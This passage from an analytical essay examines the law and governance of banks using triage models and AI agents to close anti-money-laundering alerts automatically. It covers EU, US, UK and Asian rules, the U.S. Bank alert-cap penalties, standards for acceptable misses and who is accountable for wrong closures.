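Banks therefore don't need the fraud exception, which may not cover laundering because the two are different offences. The entries on law enforcement concern systems that the authorities use or that others use on their behalf. A bank that monitors its customers is performing its own legal duty, although one could argue that it does so for the benefit of the police. The Act's introductory statements weaken that argument because they exclude even the administrative analysis that financial intelligence units carry out under anti-money-laundering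 law. It would be strange to treat a bank's first review of an alert more strictly than the unit's analysis of the resulting report.

Triage models profile people, but under the Act that makes a system high-risk only if it is already on the list. The Dutch Banking Association also concludes that anti-money-laundering systems are outside the high-risk category. It sees no gap in protection, because the GDPR and the new regulation already cover the field. That may be true for customers whom a bank wrongly suspects, but neither law contains much about alerts that a bank wrongly closes.

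The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postpones the obligations for high-risk systems, so banks will have more time to comply if they are wrong about the list.

### American law and the people it names

US law requires every bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme with four parts: internal controls, independent testing, one or more people in charge of daily compliance, and staff training. People must therefore run and test the programme, but the law doesn't assign a person to each alert. In joint answers published in October 2025, regulators clarified that banks needn't document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

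According to FinCEN's proposed rule *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme must by law be performed by "persons in the United States". Software isn't a person in the ordinary sense, so a critic could object to letting it close alerts.

But the duty concerns the programme as a whole, and the debate about it has been over staff abroad. Many commenters on an earlier version of the rule asked FinCEN to let banks keep overseas staff, as long as the person responsible for the programme was in the United States. If an employee abroad may close an alert under that arrangement, this provision gives little reason to stop software from doing so.

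### The guidance of April 2026

Guidance fills in some of the detail. On 17 April 2026, three US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, issued joint guidance on model risk management (SR 26-2 in the Federal Reserve's version), which is how a bank tests, approves and monitors the models it relies on. It replaced both the 2011 guidance that had been the main US text on the subject and a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance. The OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the handbook its examiners used.

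The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

Its effect on automatic closure depends on its definition of a model, "a complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI. Suppose the café is in Ohio and a large US bank closes the same alert with three different kinds of software.

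| What closes the alert | Does the guidance cover it? | What the guidance offers the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule: close if the cash is within 20% of last August's total and no deposit is just below $10,000 | Normally not | Nothing specific |
| A triage model: close if the score is below 3% | Yes | Principles for testing, validation, monitoring and independent challenge |
| An AI agent that searches the records and writes a reason | No | A reminder to choose suitable controls under the bank's own risk management |

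In all three cases, the bank has the same duty to report what it has reason to suspect, and the law does not require a person to read the alert.

The line between a rule and a model isn't always clear. If a developer chose 20% because it seemed sensible, the rule falls outside the definition. If she derived it from the standard deviation of cash takings at 5,000 cafés, the design is based on a statistical theory, but the rule may still be too simple to be "complex". The bank should test the rule either way, because a badly chosen percentage can close as many suspicious alerts as a badly trained model.

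The guidance describes substantial human work in overseeing the triage model. It treats models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others. It describes validation before first use, followed by continued monitoring, as normal practice. It also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical examination by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A validator who finds that the model closes most trafficking alerts but can't persuade anyone to fix it doesn't meet that description.

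The guidance also warns that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and may call for further analysis. This is relevant to a bank that built a score to rank alerts and later uses it to close the lowest-ranked ones. If staff eventually read the whole queue, a ranking error only delays an alert's review, but once the software closes alerts, the same error can end the investigation.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which is a weakness from the point of view of crime victims. A wrongly closed trafficking alert may cost a bank nothing unless an authority penalises the bank. A bank that followed the definition literally could give more attention to a model that misprices loans than to one that misses traffickers.

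The exclusion of AI agents leaves banks with the least specific guidance for the software whose behaviour is hardest to predict. The supervisors explain that generative and agentic AI is "novel and rapidly evolving", and detailed standards written in April 2026 might have become outdated quickly. The OCC announced that the agencies would soon request information on how banks use these systems. In the meantime, a bank that uses a triage model to close its lowest-scoring alerts and an agent to handle the rest has guidance only for the triage model.

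The guidance excludes agents, but a bank must still detect and report suspicious activity whatever software it uses. A bank that called its triage model an agent would gain little, because the guidance it avoided is unenforceable.

### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

A binding rule may follow. FinCEN proposed new requirements for anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026 and withdrew a 2024 proposal. Three other agencies published matching proposals the same day, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. All of these rules were apparently still proposals on 26 October 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) described them. If adopted as proposed, FinCEN's rule will take effect 12 months after the agency issues the final version, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN's Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

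The proposal would favour ranking alerts by risk. It would write into regulation the principle, which Congress has already adopted, that banks should direct more attention and resources towards higher-risk customers and activities "rather than toward lower-risk customers and activities". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a 2025 speech that FinCEN quotes, promising to "explicitly permit financial institutions to de-prioritize lower risks". However, giving an alert less attention differs from giving it none, and a bank still needs evidence that the alerts it ranks last are low-risk.

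Under FinCEN's proposal, a bank would have to establish a suitable programme and then implement it "in all material respects". According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*, FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. A bank could therefore defend a programme that wrongly closes a few alerts.

Once a bank had properly established its programme, its supervisors could take certain actions only over the most serious failures to implement it (FinCEN, 2026). The Federal Reserve's version contrasts "significant or systemic" failures with "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. A single wrong closure would presumably be isolated, while a model that closed every trafficking alert would look systemic. The imagined bank's 200 wrong closures out of 40,000 lie in between, and how supervisors classify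 them might depend on whether they had anything in common.

Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists some failures that FinCEN would consider material. They include repeatedly failing to carry out controls because of inadequate resources, leaving higher risks poorly covered because of gaps in risk assessment, and certain serious data problems. The first would apply to a bank that ranks its alerts sensibly but never has enough staff to read the important ones. The rule would therefore be more lenient towards a bank that closes low-risk alerts on good evidence than towards one that closes alerts because it lacks the staff to review them.

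Banks would also have to review the government's list of priority crimes and include them in their risk assessments where appropriate, according to a FinCEN fact sheet (2026). Human trafficking has been on that list since 2021. A bank whose software closed trafficking alerts as readily as alerts about December takings would find it hard to claim that it had taken the list into account, even if its overall recall was high.

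FinCEN openly favours AI. The law firm Pillsbury quotes FinCEN as saying that banks that "responsibly experiment with innovative technologies" will face no additional enforcement risk "solely based on the use" of them. FinCEN's Director would also consider a bank's use of innovative tools, including AI, when deciding whether to take enforcement action, according to RegTech Analyst's *FinCEN’s AI signal is reshaping AML compliance now*.

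These statements give banks only limited protection. The word "solely" means that a bank wouldn't be faulted just for using an AI agent, but it could still be faulted for what the agent missed. FinCEN would reward banks for using AI responsibly without spelling out what that requires, such as how many closed alerts to sample or when a person must step in. Mondaq's article on the revisions lists the effective deployment of AI among the reforms that the proposal doesn't cover.

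### The United Kingdom

British regulations require a bank to scrutinise its customers' transactions and check that they fit what it knows about each customer. As in the EU, the duty falls on the bank, which can use software to perform it. But the bank must also appoint a nominated officer, to whom employees report their suspicions. The officer must consider each report in light of the relevant information available to the bank and decide whether it gives grounds for suspicion.

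An employee's written concern about a customer is such a report, but an alert from a cash rule normally isn't, because nobody has formed a suspicion yet. If a British bank's software scored and closed employees' reports along with other alerts, as Merrill Lynch's could, it would be making a decision that the regulations give to a person. The bank should therefore separate those reports from ordinary alerts before any automatic closure.

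The FCA has no special rule on closing alerts with AI. It said in 2025 that it did not plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing framework, which requires effective controls against financial crime and makes named senior managers responsible for parts of the business. Its non-binding guide to financial crime supports the responsible use of new approaches to transaction monitoring. The FCA's fine for Starling, whose screening systems lacked formal testing, shows that the existing framework can apply to a bank's software.

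British data protection law has also moved away from the EU's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally lets software make significant decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, such as a chance to contest the decision, though the Act keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A British bank that relies on an employee's quick click therefore faces much the same question as a bank in the EU about whether that click counts as meaningful involvement.

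### Hong Kong and Singapore

Hong Kong's supervisor, the HKMA, has come closest to accepting automatic closure in practice. One of its reports gives the example of a bank that samples the alerts its software discounts. This example isn't a legal rule, but a bank that copies the arrangement, including the sampling, can reasonably expect the HKMA to accept automatic closure in principle. In September 2024, the HKMA also asked banks to study whether AI could improve their monitoring of suspicious activity.

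The territory's anti-money-laundering ordinance sets a firmer limit. If a transaction is complex, unusually large or unusual in pattern, and has no apparent economic or lawful purpose, the bank must examine its background and purpose and record the findings in writing. The café owner's deposit has an apparent purpose, because cafés take in cash in August. A €900,000 payment from his account to a shipping company does not, so the bank would have to examine it. A score of 1% would not meet this requirement, because it is not a finding about why he made the payment.

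This kind of rule suits an AI agent better than a triage model, because an agent can look for an invoice and write down what it found, whereas a triage model produces only a number. The agent's note would satisfy the rule only if the agent had examined the payment, and a well-written note doesn't prove that it did.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) imposes a similar duty through a binding notice. Banks must pay special attention to complex or unusual transactions with no apparent purpose, inquire into their background as far as possible and document the findings. The notice doesn't expressly require a person to do this for every alert.

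In November 2025, MAS proposed guidelines on managing the risks of AI at all financial institutions. They would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI and call for controls, including human oversight, proportionate to the risk of each use. They would also cover generative AI and AI agents, which the US supervisors left out five months later. Under Singapore's approach, a bank would have to apply stricter controls to an agent that closes alerts than to one that corrects spelling. This seems better than waiting, because the supervisor can set out who is responsible without knowing how future agents will work.

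### A person in each decision, or people in charge of the system

Human oversight has two meanings in these texts. Under one, a person takes part in each decision and can change it. Under the other, people decide what the software may do, test it, watch the results and intervene when something goes wrong, but don't see most individual cases.

| Text | Who has to do what | Idea of oversight | Binding? |
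|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation, Article 76 | A person intervenes in the listed decisions about a customer | Each decision | From July 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person takes part in decisions with significant effects, unless an exception applies | Each decision | Yes |
| UK rules on the nominated officer | The officer considers each internal report | Each decision | Yes |
| EU regulation, Article 75 | People oversee the AI processes whose results banks share | The system | From July 2027 |
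| US programme requirements | Named people run and test the programme | The system | Yes |
| US guidance of April 2026 | Independent experts challenge the model | The system | No |
| AMLA's draft guidelines | The bank validates material changes to its monitoring | The system | No |
| Proposed Singaporean guidelines | Boards and managers oversee the use of AI | The system | No |

Article 76 of the European Union's regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" in particular decisions, while Article 75 lets banks share information generated by AI only if the processes behind it "were subject to adequate human oversight". A lawyer would normally assume that the difference in wording was deliberate, which makes it harder to read a requirement for a person in every decision into the rest of the regulation.

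For some high-risk systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the EU's AI Act explicitly requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. Neither the Act nor the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation contains a comparably explicit requirement for closing an alert.

For closures, then, most of the texts support having people supervise the system. The texts that call for a person to be involved in each decision mainly protect customers from harm by the bank, such as a refused account. Victims of crime have weaker protection because they depend on how well the bank supervises its software. But requiring a person to confirm every closure wouldn't necessarily help them if that person had only a minute to review each one and missed most of the mistakes.

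Whoever is in charge of the system must also have the power to intervene. The Dutch Banking Association wants operational controls that the software can't override, and people with the mandate, competence and training to step in. At Merrill Lynch, people found the problem years before the threshold changed. If the imagined bank's cash data fail to arrive one night, somebody on duty must be able to stop the closures before 02:11 without waiting for a committee to meet.

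## Who decides how much may be missed, and who answers for it?

When the imagined Dutch bank set its software to close every alert that scores below 3%, it accepted about 200 wrong closures a year. If 42% of those would have led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), as assumed earlier, the authorities lose about 84 reports a year. A bank that relies on analysts also misses crime, but nobody there has to state how much. With software, the number of misses follows from the cut-off, so whoever approves the cut-off also approves that number.

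The Dutch Banking Association wants banks to set a clear risk appetite for missed suspicious behaviour before a model closes any alerts. "We have no appetite for money laundering" is unworkable because, taken literally, it forbids closing any alert. The imagined bank could instead accept at most 250 wrong closures a year, which means a recall of at least 95%. It could require the same recall separately for human trafficking and for fraud against pensioners, and state how large a sample must support each figure.

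### From proposal to approval

Developers usually propose the cut-off, because they have the test results. At the European bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, the model's owner in management then set the risk appetite together with a risk committee and the departments concerned. A joint decision draws on more knowledge, but after a serious miss each participant can point to the others. A bank can keep the discussion joint and still have one executive sign. It might divide the work like this:

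| Who | Job | What they shouldn't decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Propose several cut-offs, with the wrong closures expected at each | How many are acceptable |
| Validators | Try to prove the developers' estimates wrong | The bank's risk appetite |
| Compliance officer | Check which crimes the closures would miss, and object if necessary | Whether the estimates are sound |
| Senior executive | Approve the number of misses and sign for it | Whether the estimates are sound |
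| Duty manager | Stop the closures when something breaks | When to restart them |

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance warns about conflicts of interest between the people who build a model and those who validate it. At the imagined bank, 40,000 closures save the work of about eight analysts. If the validator reports to the manager whose budget gains from this saving, an unfavourable finding would cost that manager about eight salaries.

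The executive can defend or reject a proposed number of closures without understanding boosted trees, but does need to see how many reviews each increase saves and how many wrong closures it adds. Going from 20,000 closures to 40,000 saves 20,000 reviews and adds 180 wrong closures. At €50 a review, the bank saves about €5,600 for each additional wrong closure. Going from 40,000 to 50,000 saves only about €1,700 for each one.

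### Stopping the software

The Dutch Banking Association recommends a monitoring plan that names the responsible people and fixes the dates, methods and sample sizes in advance. If a model has drifted, the bank must retrain it, possibly validate it again, or retire it. These steps suit a slow decline, but the software keeps closing alerts while the bank retrains the model, so somebody must be able to pause it first.

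Some triggers can be numerical. The association suggests running the finished model on many random subsamples of the test data to see how much its results vary by chance. If recall stays between 95% and 97% in nearly all of them, a later estimate of 90% needs an explanation, although the bank must also allow for the wide margin of error in a small sample of closures. Other triggers are events:

| What happens | Who acts | First response |
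|---|---|---|
| Cash data fail to arrive one night | Duty manager | Stop every closure that depends on them |
| Samples point to more than 250 wrong closures a year | Model owner | Stop closing the type of alert with the most errors, and draw a larger sample |
| A trafficking case turns up among the closed alerts | Compliance officer | Have people review all closures from the same rule |
| The supplier replaces an agent's language model | Model owner | Stop the agent until the new version passes its tests |

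Pausing AI closures should be easy, and restarting them should require approval from the executive who signed the original policy. At 40,000 closures a year, a pause returns about 160 alerts to the analysts every working day, which is 53 hours of work at 20 minutes each. The bank needs seven extra people from the first morning, and if it has dismissed them, it can't sustain a pause for long.

### Three standards for comparison

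Before approving a cut-off, the bank also has to decide what standard the software must meet. The strictest is that it may not miss any case the old process caught. This has some support in law, since a US bank must report every transaction above the dollar limit that it has reason to suspect, with no allowance for a small percentage of omissions. The standard also suits automatic closure better than most changes to monitoring, because an analyst would otherwise have opened every alert the software closes.

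Hardly any model can meet that standard, though. The imagined bank would lose about eight SARs a year even if it closed only the 20,000 lowest-scoring alerts. If it replayed last year's 2,100 SARs and lost none, the rule of three would still allow for about three losses a year. A new team of analysts would fail too, because competent analysts disagree about borderline cases. The legal argument is also weaker than it seems, because a bank must report the suspicions it has reason to hold and run reasonably designed controls, but it has no duty to detect every crime.

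The Dutch Banking Association calls "no SAR left behind" unrealistic and asks for a net improvement instead. The best argument for this is that society benefits from the total amount of crime banks uncover, whichever process uncovers it. With automatic closure, the gain has to come from the analysts' saved time. Suppose analysts use all the hours saved on 40,000 closures to examine 40,000 new leads. At least 200 of those leads, or 0.5%, must deserve investigation to make up for the 200 wrong closures. If the bank spends only half the hours on new leads, the required share rises to 1%, and if it cuts the analysts' jobs instead, it has no new leads to make up for the wrong closures.

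The association's examples of net improvement are looser than this. They include finding more SARs, missing fewer cases at similar efficiency, and simply reducing false positives. Read literally, the last example would let a bank pass by closing 39,800 harmless alerts along with 200 that mattered. The association presumably doesn't intend that, because it also wants improvements in effectiveness and across individual risks. Without the condition on individual risks, a bank could miss five trafficking cases, file fifty more reports on structured cash and still claim a net improvement. Filing more reports also doesn't excuse a bank from reporting a suspicion it already has.

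A bank could also require the software to do at least as well as human reviewers. People already close most alerts and sometimes get it wrong, and a defrauded pensioner loses the same savings whether a person or software missed the fraud. Even when a reviewer notices something suspicious, the bank may not report it. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, a 2018 press release from federal prosecutors in New York, describes how an investigator at U.S. Bank looked into Scott Tucker, a payday lender who used sham accounts in the names of companies nominally owned by Native American tribes. The investigator told supervisors in 2011 that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed those accounts but kept others open, took in another $176 million from his business, and filed no SAR until prosecutors served a subpoena in November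 2013.

This standard is hard to apply because good data on human error is lacking. A bank can have experienced staff re-review a sample of the alerts its analysts closed, but it must then decide whether the software should match a careful analyst or one with 400 alerts to clear by evening. A model also makes the same mistake every time, so an offender who finds it can keep exploiting it, whereas human mistakes tend to be scattered.

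The software's misses also add to the analysts', because it screens alerts before they do and doesn't replace them. Suppose 5,000 alerts deserve investigation and analysts working without software wrongly close 10% of them, or 500. Software that wrongly closes only 200, or 4%, has a lower miss rate than the analysts. But they still handle the other 4,800 and miss 480 of those, which brings the total to 680. To bring it back to 500, the time saved would have to help the analysts cut their own miss rate from 10% to about 6%.

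Net improvement is the most workable of these standards, but only if the bank compares the whole process before and after, counts each serious crime separately and can show how it used the hours saved. The strict standard is still useful for finding faults. Each old SAR that the software would have missed is worth having a person review, because several of the same kind may reveal a blind spot.

### How much a lost report matters

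Some bankers would say that 84 lost SARs hardly matter. The usual evidence is a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks and wants lighter reporting duties. Among members that kept count, a median of 4% of SARs led to an inquiry from law enforcement. At that rate, about three of the 84 would have done so. The 19 banks in the study employed over 14,000 people in anti-money-laundering and related compliance, and spent about $2.4 billion on it.

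A lawyer at Adams & Reese shares the lobbyists' complaint about quality. In the firm's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, the lawyer recalls that many suspicious activity reports were based on cash activity or on unusual but lawful conduct, and often left out information investigators needed.

The 4% figure is nevertheless a weak measure of value. It describes 2017 and leaves out reports that investigators used without contacting the bank. Law enforcement agencies told GAO they were concerned that a proposal to double the dollar limits for reporting would harm investigations by reducing the intelligence available. Doubling the limits would have cut SARs by 21% in 2018. The agencies' view is also biased, because the banks pay for the reports.

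Even if only three of the 84 would have helped an investigation, the bank couldn't tell which three, because its model predicts whether staff would have filed a report, not whether the police would have used it. The evidence does support accepting more misses among routine reports than among serious ones. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, leans towards this view in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, which lists providing highly useful information in defined priority areas as one factor in an effective programme.

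### U.S. Bank's alert limits

U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, let the size of its staff determine how much suspicious activity it would miss. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from at least 2009 until July 2014 the bank configured its commercial transaction-monitoring program, Searchspace, to produce a set number of alerts each month. It also capped the alerts from the six most productive of its 22 queries, which were rules for spotting suspicious patterns. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts worked was "based solely on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators.

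The bank also suppressed repeat alerts. Once an account had produced an alert, the same queries could not raise another for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the first alert had led to a SAR. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this had blocked about 6,900 alerts worth investigating. The bank also left many of the alerts that did appear unread. In June 2013, a review of wire transfers found more than 57,000 customers with alerts, some possibly duplicates, of which the bank had examined fewer than 100.

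The bank knew from its own tests what it was missing. From 2007, investigators reviewed samples of alerts just below the thresholds. In December 2009, the anti-money-laundering officer warned the chief compliance officer in a memo that a regulator could easily argue the tests should lead the bank to work more alerts, and that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". In November 2011, staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions tested over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York gives a range of just over 25% to 80%. Some employees wanted the thresholds lowered, but in April 2012 the bank ended the tests and kept the thresholds.

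Nobody independent checked the system either. The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, had asked for independent validation, but the manager who ran Searchspace wrote the validation reports himself and had a colleague read and sign them. He told the colleague that outside auditors would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and that, until a regulator insisted, "you are sufficient".

The OCC had also warned the bank several times against limiting its monitoring to what its staff could handle. Bank officials responded by hiding the limits. One employee left resource constraints out of the minutes of a meeting. In 2013, staff drafted a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps as a risk, but the chief compliance officer deleted the references to them.

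When U.S. Bank later reviewed parts of this period, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 late SARs on more than $700 million of transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of those SARs, worth over $318 million, to the suppressed alerts. The reviews produced about nine SARs per hundred alerts, roughly double the rate at the large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the bank had been skipping the alerts least likely to lead to a SAR.

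The penalties overlap, so adding up the announced amounts would overstate the total, which the parent company, U.S. Bancorp (2018), put at $613 million. U.S. Bancorp agreed to a $528 million penalty, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million fine from the OCC, in return for a two-year deferral of criminal charges. FinCEN assessed $185 million but collected $70 million, counting the rest as paid through the criminal settlement. The Federal Reserve (2018) took separate action. The penalties also covered failures unrelated to the caps, including the Tucker accounts and some 5,000 inaccurate reports of cash transactions.

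In 2020, FinCEN also announced a $450,000 penalty against Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, for failing to prevent violations during his tenure. According to Banking Dive, FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said that both subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping alerts was "dangerous and ill-advised". The penalty was less than a thousandth of what the company paid, but LaFontaine had to answer for a limit on alerts without anyone having to show that he had mishandled a particular one.

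### What carries over to learned models

FinCEN describes a system of rules and numerical limits at U.S. Bank, with no learned model. The penalties against Merrill Lynch and Bank of America also concerned thresholds and risk weights. These cases therefore apply to AI only by analogy.

The analogy is close where a bank has test results and ignores them. The duty to report is the same whether a person set the cut-off or a model helped to choose it. If half the alerts just below the cut-off would lead to SARs, the bank has reason to suspect activity that it isn't investigating. Stopping the tests makes its position worse, because it then knows of a problem and has chosen not to investigate it.

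The Dutch Banking Association's paper suggests that thresholds which adjust automatically can help when "resource availability" fluctuates. However, a threshold that rises whenever analysts are on holiday comes close to U.S. Bank's practice of fitting the number of alerts to the number of staff. A bank could let the threshold move as long as closures stay within a range that its samples have shown to be safe, for example between 20,000 and 40,000 a year, without letting staff shortages push them beyond it.

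The comparison fails because the imagined bank selects alerts much better than U.S. Bank did. At the imagined bank, 0.9% of the alerts between the 20,000th and the 40,000th deserve investigation, and fewer still would end in a SAR. U.S. Bank's 50% is more than fifty times as high. A bank that knows a few of its 40,000 closures are wrong, but not which ones, has no obvious reason to suspect any particular customer. U.S. Bank also deceived its supervisor, so its position differs from that of a bank that openly documents its cut-off and keeps sampling.

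A good model makes failures harder to detect. If half the cases below the limit are reportable, ten reviews will all come back clean only about one time in a thousand. At a miss rate of 0.5%, even 300 reviews will all come back clean more than one time in five. Even an honest executive therefore has less evidence to go on than U.S. Bank's managers had, which also makes carelessness easier to excuse.

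### People who can be penalised

In FinCEN's view, a US bank doesn't meet its duty to put someone in charge of daily compliance if that person lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. Individuals who wilfully violate the law can face civil penalties, and reckless disregard and wilful blindness both count as wilful for this purpose. An executive who avoids sampling closed alerts so as not to learn the result could therefore still be penalised.

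The compliance officer's role in such cases varies. At U.S. Bank, the anti-money-laundering officer asked for more staff in 2009 and 2010. At another US bank, according to the consultancy Compliance Services Group, FinCEN found that the compliance officer had reduced the number of alerts analysts reviewed without sufficient risk-based justification. Those analysts were reviewing an average of 100 alerts a day.

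In the United Kingdom, employees report suspicions to a nominated officer, who commits a criminal offence by failing, without a reasonable excuse, to pass on a report that gives grounds for suspicion. The maximum sentence is five years. But the offence depends on an employee having reported something, and if software closes an alert before anyone forms a suspicion, the officer receives no report. Regulators would then look to the senior managers' regime. When a bank breaks the rules, they can penalise the manager responsible for that area if the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. For automatic closure, reasonable steps would surely include reading the sample results.

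Part 504 of the New York financial regulator's rules goes further, requiring the board or a senior officer of each state-licensed bank to certify every year that, to the best of their knowledge, the bank's monitoring programme complies. The bank must document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them, keep reviewing them, and specify who decides which alerts lead to a report. Whoever certifies a system that closes alerts is in effect vouching for its cut-off. The rule does not cover nationally chartered banks such as U.S. Bank.

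From July 2027, an EU regulation will make one member of a bank's management body responsible for compliance, in addition to the compliance officer.

Personal liability gives managers a reason to act on bad test results, but it can also discourage them from running tests that might reveal problems. In December 2012, U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer rebuked the new anti-money-laundering officer for putting his concerns in an email. If an authority punished managers only for ignoring test results, they could avoid punishment by never testing. The authority has to treat a failure to test at least as severely, and give some credit to managers whose samples found errors that the bank then fixed.

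### Suppliers and shared models

Many banks will buy the software that closes their alerts. A bank can't shift its liability for reporting to the supplier of an AI tool, according to Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024). The bank still has to investigate the supplier, test the product and check its quality. A contract can require the supplier to refund fees or cover part of a fine, but the bank remains responsible for finding and reporting suspicious activity.

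The EU's new regulation is stricter about outsourcing. A bank can outsource many tasks, though it remains fully liable for them, but it may not outsource approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. So a supplier can recommend the 3% cut-off, but the bank has to approve it. A default setting that nobody at the bank has examined would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

Testing a purchased model is harder because the supplier may keep the code and training data secret. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve still expects banks to validate and monitor such models. For closed alerts, a bank can do much of this without the code or training data. It can run the product on its own past alerts, have people review a sample of the alerts the product closes, and compare results across crime types. The bank needs a contract that gives it notice of updates, access to the records of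 each closure, and the ability to stop the software without asking the supplier.

A model that many banks share creates a different risk, because an offender who gets past it at one bank can expect to get past it at the others. If thirty banks use a product that misses laundering through trade invoices, each may see too few cases to notice a pattern. The supplier is better placed to spot the problem, and could also learn about rare crimes from more examples than any single bank has. But confidentiality rules limit how far it can pool SARs, and Law360 advises banks to find out whether a supplier will use their data to train models or serve other customers. Banks that share a product can still compare their miss rates by crime type without revealing anything about individual customers.

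Leaving the whole duty with the bank is sensible, because the bank knows the customer and holds the records. But the supplier may be the only one who can fix the model. A bank that can't get a fault fixed has to stop using the product for the affected alerts, even mid-contract.

### Alerts that nobody owns

When an analyst closes an alert, she writes a comment and her manager answers for her work. Automatic closure breaks this chain of accountability. At the European bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, investigators weren't accountable for what the software closed, and the researchers concluded that liability had moved to the developers. A data scientist there said the investigators' department was concerned only with decisions people made. A planner responsible for all of a country's alerts told the researchers, "I don't have the power to decide anything".

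It is odd for the responsibility to end up with developers. They can explain the score and improve the features, but they can't hire investigators, decide how many trafficking cases the bank may miss, or tell the board that the savings aren't worth it. The executives who can do those things can't inspect the model, so each group can truthfully say that the part that went wrong was someone else's responsibility.

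The executives' excuse is weaker than it sounds, because the head of an investigations team can't inspect her analysts' minds either, and she manages them by checking samples of their work. An executive can supervise software in the same way, using the number of closures, the errors people found, the crimes involved and what has changed since the last report. If nobody can provide those figures, the executive has a good reason to refuse approval.

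The simplest remedy is to assign responsibility for automatic closures in the same way as for human ones. One named executive would answer for every alert the bank closes and have authority over both the investigators and the cut-off. If the software missed too much, that executive could lower the cut-off and find staff to read the extra alerts without having to persuade another department.

That executive might still prefer not to pass on bad news. U.S. Bank had staff who understood the limits, tests measuring the damage and a presentation on both the caps and the danger of a fine. But the chief compliance officer edited this information before the chief executive saw it. The people who review closed alerts should therefore send their sample results directly to the board, not through anyone whose budget depends on those results.
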